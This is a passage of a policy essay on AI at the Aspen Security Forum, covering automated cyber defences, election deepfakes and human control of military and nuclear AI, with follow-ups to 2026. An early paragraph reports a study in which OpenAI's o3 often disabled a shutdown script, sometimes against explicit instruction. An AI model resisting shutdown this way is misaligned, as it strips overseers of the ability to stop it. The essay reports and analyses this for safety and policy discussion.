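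The exception is easier to justify than Smith made it sound. He presented brakes as a form of human control, but a circuit breaker cuts the current by itself because a person would be too slow, and someone resets it afterwards. Software that disconnects an infected laptop works the same way. If it makes a mistake, an employee loses an hour's work and an administrator reconnects the machine. The case for letting a machine act first is much weaker when its action reaches into somebody else's network or can't be undone. Smith's line between defence and offence only roughly follows that distinction, since a defensive system could also shut down a hospital's network.

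The comparison with a circuit breaker fails in other ways. A breaker trips when the current exceeds a fixed limit, but nobody has an equivalent number for a model that is about to do harm, which is the same problem as Prabhakar's missing test. A model may also disable its brake, which current can't do to a breaker. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the script, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. It may only have been trying to finish its work, but a brake has to work in that case too. Smith's idea of a second brake in the data centre, where the model can't easily reach it, is sensible for models that companies run themselves, but it does nothing about an open-weight model on a criminal's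 own computer.

A breaker is also useful only if switching off is safe. Once a city depends on an AI system to balance its power grid, stopping the system may be as dangerous as letting it run. Automatic defences can also fail at machine speed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Steve Clemons, who was in Aspen that day, told the 2025 forum that he couldn't get into his hotel room at two in the morning. It was an ordinary software error, but it spread so fast because security software has deep access to customers' machines and updates automatically. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when their tools go wrong.

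### A promised session on deepfakes

Smith listed four kinds of cyber threat: espionage, destructive attacks, ransomware, and influence operations by China, Iran and Russia. The panel said little else about elections, although its title began with "democracy". When an audience member asked about privacy, Smith called for a national law.

The other officials that day discussed elections without mentioning AI. Fareed Zakaria asked Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, whether Russia intended to interfere. According to the forum's transcript, Mayorkas replied that foreign governments most often use disinformation rather than manipulating the vote itself, and that election systems are secure though "not impervious to attack". He brought up AI only to explain how his department finds drugs at the border. Burns said he didn't doubt that America's rivals had the ability and the will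 to cause trouble in 2024, "through disinformation or other means", and that agencies were cooperating much better than in 2016 and even 2020. Neither interviewer asked about generative AI, so the two men may have considered it without mentioning it.

Deepfakes had come up the day before. Heidi Heitkamp said that the senator whose staff had faked him was now trying to understand how this could happen and how to protect against it. When the grandmother in the audience described ransom calls with cloned voices, Anja Manuel told her, according to the forum's transcript, that there would be "a whole session on deep fakes tomorrow". No session title on the forum's agenda mentions deepfakes, and neither does the transcript of the Joyce and Smith panel. Manuel may have meant Google's breakfast, where the company's head of trust and safety spoke, but Google's account of the trust and safety discussion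 there covers only spam and malware.

### Joyce's date

A man in the audience wanted more American cyber attacks to deter China, North Korea and Iran. Joyce said that was a matter for the White House and for Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. As an example, he cited a Cyber Command operation, which he dated to 2020, to take down Yevgeny Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency.

In the well-known operation of that kind, Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access on the day of the 2018 midterms, *The Washington Post* reported in February 2019. President Trump confirmed the operation in a July 2020 interview. Cyber Command also acted before the 2020 election, notably against Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Joyce may therefore have confused the two years, or he may have meant a later operation that is still secret.

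The example is also weak evidence for deterrence. Cutting a company's connection for a few days disrupts it, but Prigozhin's people were back at work before the 2020 election. Joyce himself told the questioner that cyber attacks don't always deter other cyber attacks.

### The 2024 election

On a panel about AI and democracy at the July 2024 forum, Teresa Hutson of Microsoft said her company had been at the Republican convention that week to train campaigns to deal with deepfakes, and would do the same for the Democrats in Chicago, according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said her company had taken down several influence operations, and that the people behind them, like everybody else, "don't really know how to use this stuff yet".

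The companies had also largely reversed Joyce's idea, as Makanju and Hutson wanted to label authentic material at its source more than to catch fakes afterwards. Makanju described a "digital passport" that travels with a picture and records where it came from. Hutson said Microsoft was working with the BBC so that people could check whether a clip with the BBC's logo was really from the BBC. Labelling avoids the race between forgers and detectors, but a screenshot usually removes the record, and most genuine pictures never had one. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, thought that technology was rarely the cause of the problem. She said Stalin had aimed propaganda at Black Americans in the 1920s and 1930s because they had so much to be disaffected about.

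The election mostly proved the calmer speakers right. Its best-known deepfake was a January 2024 phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. An American political consultant had ordered it, not a foreign government, and Biden won easily. In September the intelligence agencies said that AI was improving and speeding up foreign influence operations but hadn't revolutionised them. Some of that autumn's most prominent Russian fakes, such as a video of a man destroying ballots in Pennsylvania, were filmed with real people. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from around the world and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

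These findings concern public fakes, which journalists can find and rebut. Hutson had said that "one to one" contacts were trickier, and later evidence supports her. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans chatted with a model that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. The participants had agreed to the conversation, however, and voters outside the study may not sit through one. In 2025 someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers, the kind of deepfake Badanes had told the forum she considered a real current threat. Officials said the attempts were crude and had failed.

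### 2026

Burns's remark about cooperation held up well in 2024, when the FBI and two other agencies publicly blamed Russia for the Pennsylvania video a day after it spread. But in February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency stopped its work on election disinformation around the same time.

Much of the public evidence now comes from the AI companies. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes two campaigns. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly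 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments, which are closest to what people feared in 2023, drew little attention. Both campaigns used AI to write but relied on older methods to reach people, namely a respectable-looking institute and editors willing to print a stranger's article. OpenAI sees only how people use its own products, though, and a careful operator would use an open-weight model.

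Less is known about the midterms of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a fake is unlikely to have decided who controls them, though it could have mattered in a close race. A 2018 executive order gives the director of national intelligence 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference, so this assessment is due by 18 December.

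## 21 July: AI in weapons and nuclear decisions

On the last day of the forum, Anja Manuel told the audience that she had been optimistic all week and that they should now "get ready to be terrified". In a half-hour session, she, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department and Mark Esper, the former defense secretary, discussed whether international agreements could still limit new weapons. All three supported requiring that a person, not a machine, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States have since endorsed this limit together, but neither can check that the other complies.

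### Manuel's three dangers

Manuel was worried about AI that writes malicious code, drones that choose and attack targets by themselves, and AI that designs poisons. She said little about the code, except that AI would help cyber defence too.

On drones, she said the United States was "holding the line" on keeping a human in the loop, while Ukraine was very close to having drones that could find and attack a target without one. American policy was looser than that. The standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised that January, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet without approving each shot. As evidence from Ukraine, she cited a recent "dogfight between two unmanned drones", but this proves little because people can fly both drones by remote control. She was right, though, that Ukrainian drones were becoming more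 autonomous. Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so Ukrainian makers have since fitted many drones with software that keeps following a target without it. The pilot still picks the target but can't call off the attack once the link is lost.

The poisons came from a real study, but she got much of it wrong. According to the forum's transcript, she said that researchers in Switzerland had asked an AI for toxic substances "a couple of months ago", and that within hours it had produced 40,000 new ones and "invented VX". Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins had published the study, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, in March 2022, sixteen months before the panel. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, and had done the work for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons.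 In under six hours, the company's software listed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. They included VX, a nerve agent known since the 1950s.

The molecules existed only in a computer. Manuel said that the researchers hadn't let the substances out "in the wild", which could wrongly suggest that someone had made them. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would still have to make it. The study was still a serious warning, because a small company had done this with its ordinary research tools. Those tools weren't a chatbot, so the voluntary commitments that the White House announced that day would hardly have applied to them. Sanger noticed this gap and asked whether governments should regulate the makers of models or restrict their customers. Manuel passed the question to Esper, who talked about the Pentagon.

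### Why Jenkins wanted norms first

Jenkins thought the old treaties on chemical and biological weapons were still important, but that new technologies would first need norms, meaning guidelines for responsible behaviour that countries adopt without a binding treaty. She thought industry would have to take part. Her main reason for starting with norms was the difficulty of verification. When Sanger asked how anyone would check that a country was keeping AI out of its nuclear decisions, she said "we're not there yet".

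New START was easier to verify than limits on AI in weapons would be. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and verification depended on counting. Missiles, bombers and submarines are big, and only a few sites build or house them. The two countries exchanged data, watched each other by satellite and could make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector looking at a drone can't see whether its software requires a person's approval, and a technician could change that setting an hour after the inspector leaves. Proper verification would require access to the code and proof that every drone runs the same version, but no army wants to show its code to an enemy who could search it for flaws. Jenkins said her department was paying for research into better verification, some of it using AI.

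She offered as a model the successful norm against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests, and 155 countries voted for a UN resolution asking others to do the same, with nine against. It is easier to tell who has broken this norm than it would be with one on AI, because blowing up a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track.

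Esper had less faith in treaties because he believed Russia was cheating on most, if not all, of its own. Yet he had wanted China in New START. He expected China to have about 1,500 deployed warheads by 2035, and said the US government still didn't know why China was building them. Inspections would at least have given the US some information about the Chinese arsenal, whereas a voluntary guideline on AI provides no such information.

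### The declaration of February 2023

Jenkins had announced the American guidelines in The Hague that February, in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Countries that endorse it agree to review AI weapons for compliance with international law, to put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles and to train the people who operate them. Countries should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't ban any weapons.

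Much of this came from the Pentagon's AI principles, which Esper had adopted in February 2020 after what he said was 18 months of work. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff can understand how a system was developed and how it works, and "governable" means that they can notice unintended behaviour and shut the system down. Esper said what he had read of the companies' new commitments was broadly consistent with the Pentagon's principles.

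Jenkins singled out the declaration's clause on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had pledged in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The February declaration asked other countries to do the same, and she hoped more would agree.

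The revised version of November 2023 dropped the clause, perhaps because most countries that might endorse it have no nuclear weapons. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Manuel had told the panel that China hadn't "totally signed up".

### A ship's gun and a nuclear launch

Sanger said people at the Pentagon talked about a human *on* the loop for nuclear decisions, not necessarily *in* it. Esper replied that "you have to be careful with hard and fast rules" and gave two examples.

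His example of a human on the loop was a ship's Phalanx gun. It can hit a missile only within about a kilometre and a half, and a typical anti-ship missile covers that distance in five seconds. A sailor who had to approve each burst would often be too late, so the sailor turns the gun on when an attack is likely and can stop it if something goes wrong. Sometimes a mistake happens too quickly for anyone to stop it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on an American frigate fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died, and the navy could accept such accidents in exchange for stopping missiles.

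Esper wanted a human in the loop for a nuclear launch. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire, while one with a human on the loop does. When that person is confused, asleep or cut off from communications, a ship is safer with a human on the loop, but for nuclear launches the world is much safer with a human in the loop. No one can undo a mistaken launch. A country that waits too long may lose some of its missiles, but the United States keeps submarines at sea so that it can still retaliate.

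Sanger's Pentagon sources may have been imprecise. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Nobody on the panel cited it. A later administration can rewrite such a review, which is a good reason to put the rule into federal law, as an essay from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) proposes.

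Most weapons fall between Esper's examples. He addressed these in March 2026, when he asked why the military shouldn't use an autonomous system if it was less likely to kill a civilian than "a 19-year-old young infantryman", according to Axios' *I don't think it's near an end any time soon* (2026). That is a fair question if somebody has measured both error rates in realistic conditions. But an enemy will try to fool the machine, and every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas other soldiers usually won't repeat one soldier's mistake.

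### Less time to decide

Sanger then objected that even if a person makes the decision, AI shortens the time for it, because the other side may be using AI to decide faster. He asked Jenkins how she would deal with this. She said that countries should discuss it, but didn't say how talks would give anyone more time. She mentioned a June speech in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers.

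Esper had just argued nearly the opposite. He said the Pentagon produced about 20 terabytes of data a day and left most of it unused, and that AI could search such data for signs that an adversary was preparing a nuclear attack. Learning of the preparations a day earlier would give a president another day to think.

Both effects are possible. AI doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, so a president would still have perhaps ten minutes to respond to one launched from Russia. The danger Sanger described is greater before any launch, during a conventional war in which software finds and strikes targets faster than commanders can follow. China-US Focus similarly warns that a battle at such speed could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them into escalating. If one side feared that a fast conventional attack was about to destroy its nuclear forces, it would have a reason to use them early.

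Time also affects how good the human decision is. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. He was able to get it right because he had other evidence and a few minutes to weigh it. An officer who gets a single AI assessment, built from the same sensors and stated with great confidence, is in the loop but has little to add. The British, French and American pledge at least covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it, since a promise that covers only the final order doesn't meet Sanger's objection.

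### From 1946 to 1963

Esper said treaties and documents were important but "won't be able to keep up" with the technology. He thought whoever mastered AI first would dominate warfare for some time, so the United States had to move faster. He also wanted guardrails (mistranscribed as "barbells").

Speakers at the forum's Defense Department panel two days earlier had talked mostly about buying technology faster and hardly mentioned AI. In Aspen Security Forum's *Addressing Today’s Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow’s Edge* (2023), Douglas Beck, who ran the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, mentioned a Navy plan to monitor the sea with AI and sensors. Christian Brose of Anduril wanted large numbers of "smaller, smarter, more autonomous systems". He warned that they wouldn't work at first and that their makers would have to improve them with the soldiers who use them. That may be the quickest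 way to get good drones, but it fits poorly with a declaration that asks countries to test autonomous weapons thoroughly.

Manuel answered the pessimists with the history of nuclear arms control. The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons in 1945, she said, and in 1946 it proposed partial UN control of the technology. The first real treaty came only in 1963, but she said the effort wasn't "quixotic". She argued that the United States, now ahead in AI, should again be "magnanimous" and start early. She added that nobody opposes laws against murder just because some people still commit it.

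The history supports her less than she suggested. The 1946 proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have given a UN authority control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first and suspected that the plan was meant to preserve the American lead. It tested its own bomb in 1949. China could suspect the same of American guidelines on AI, and an American lead in AI would not make China trust them more.

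The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from abroad. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The two sides thus banned only the tests that were easy to verify, which is Jenkins's point. Reaching that agreement took seventeen years and a near-war over Cuba.

The same history weakens Esper's argument. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and didn't let Washington dictate to Moscow. His argument would be stronger if AI speeds up the development of better AI, because a small lead could then grow. But if both governments believe that the first to master AI will dominate, both have a reason to cut testing short. Manuel's suggestion to begin with nuclear launch decisions avoids much of this problem, since neither side gives up anything it wants. She said Chinese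 participants had already agreed to this in a private dialogue led by John Allen, a retired general and former president of the Brookings Institution. She probably meant the talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since October 2019, which Sisson describes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### Sullivan on China

Jake Sullivan followed the panel on stage, and Sanger hoped he would talk about his June speech. Sullivan mentioned it only to say that Washington was ready for nuclear talks with Beijing. Nobody mentions AI by name in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan* (2023).

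Sullivan's remarks explain why an agreement with China was difficult. He said that when Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine, American officials knew how to respond because they had decades of "muscle memory" from arms control, but they had nothing like it with China. The Chinese military wouldn't talk regularly to its American counterpart. Sullivan said Beijing believed that safety measures would encourage the United States to take more risks around China, just as a driver with a seat belt will drive faster and crash. He replied that seat belts have made car accidents much less deadly.

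The US and Chinese militaries resumed high-level contact after President Biden met President Xi Jinping in November 2023. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, allowed only one extension, which Biden and President Putin had used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Asia Times noted that President Trump and Xi had spoken on 4 February, the day before.

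### Lima and Shenzhen

In September 2024, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text with a nuclear clause much like the one Jenkins had promoted. China attended but didn't sign, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

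The Lima statement is narrower than the Seoul text because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. It also required little change from either country. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and he called human control "a good place to start". A year later, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged the two governments to work out implementation and verification.

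They have made less progress on other weapons. In November 2023, 164 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining. Breaking Defense explained that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if people can neither oversee it nor switch it off once it starts. Beijing can therefore support a ban that would cover almost none of the weapons armies want to build. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

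That September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the phrase "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is close to what Sullivan had wanted in 2023.

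Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two sides described the talks differently. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but the account mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

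Even Bessent's version leaves much undefined. A rule for "any" decision would cover the Phalanx, while a rule for "major" actions might not cover a drone that kills one soldier. A human is "involved" if she approves each strike, if she watches and can stop it, or perhaps if she only switched the system on that morning. The two countries have no common vocabulary to settle this. *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) pointed out that the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had no agreed glossary, and that the American list of terms lacked "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side had begun to define.

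Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, much as Esper had argued in Aspen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
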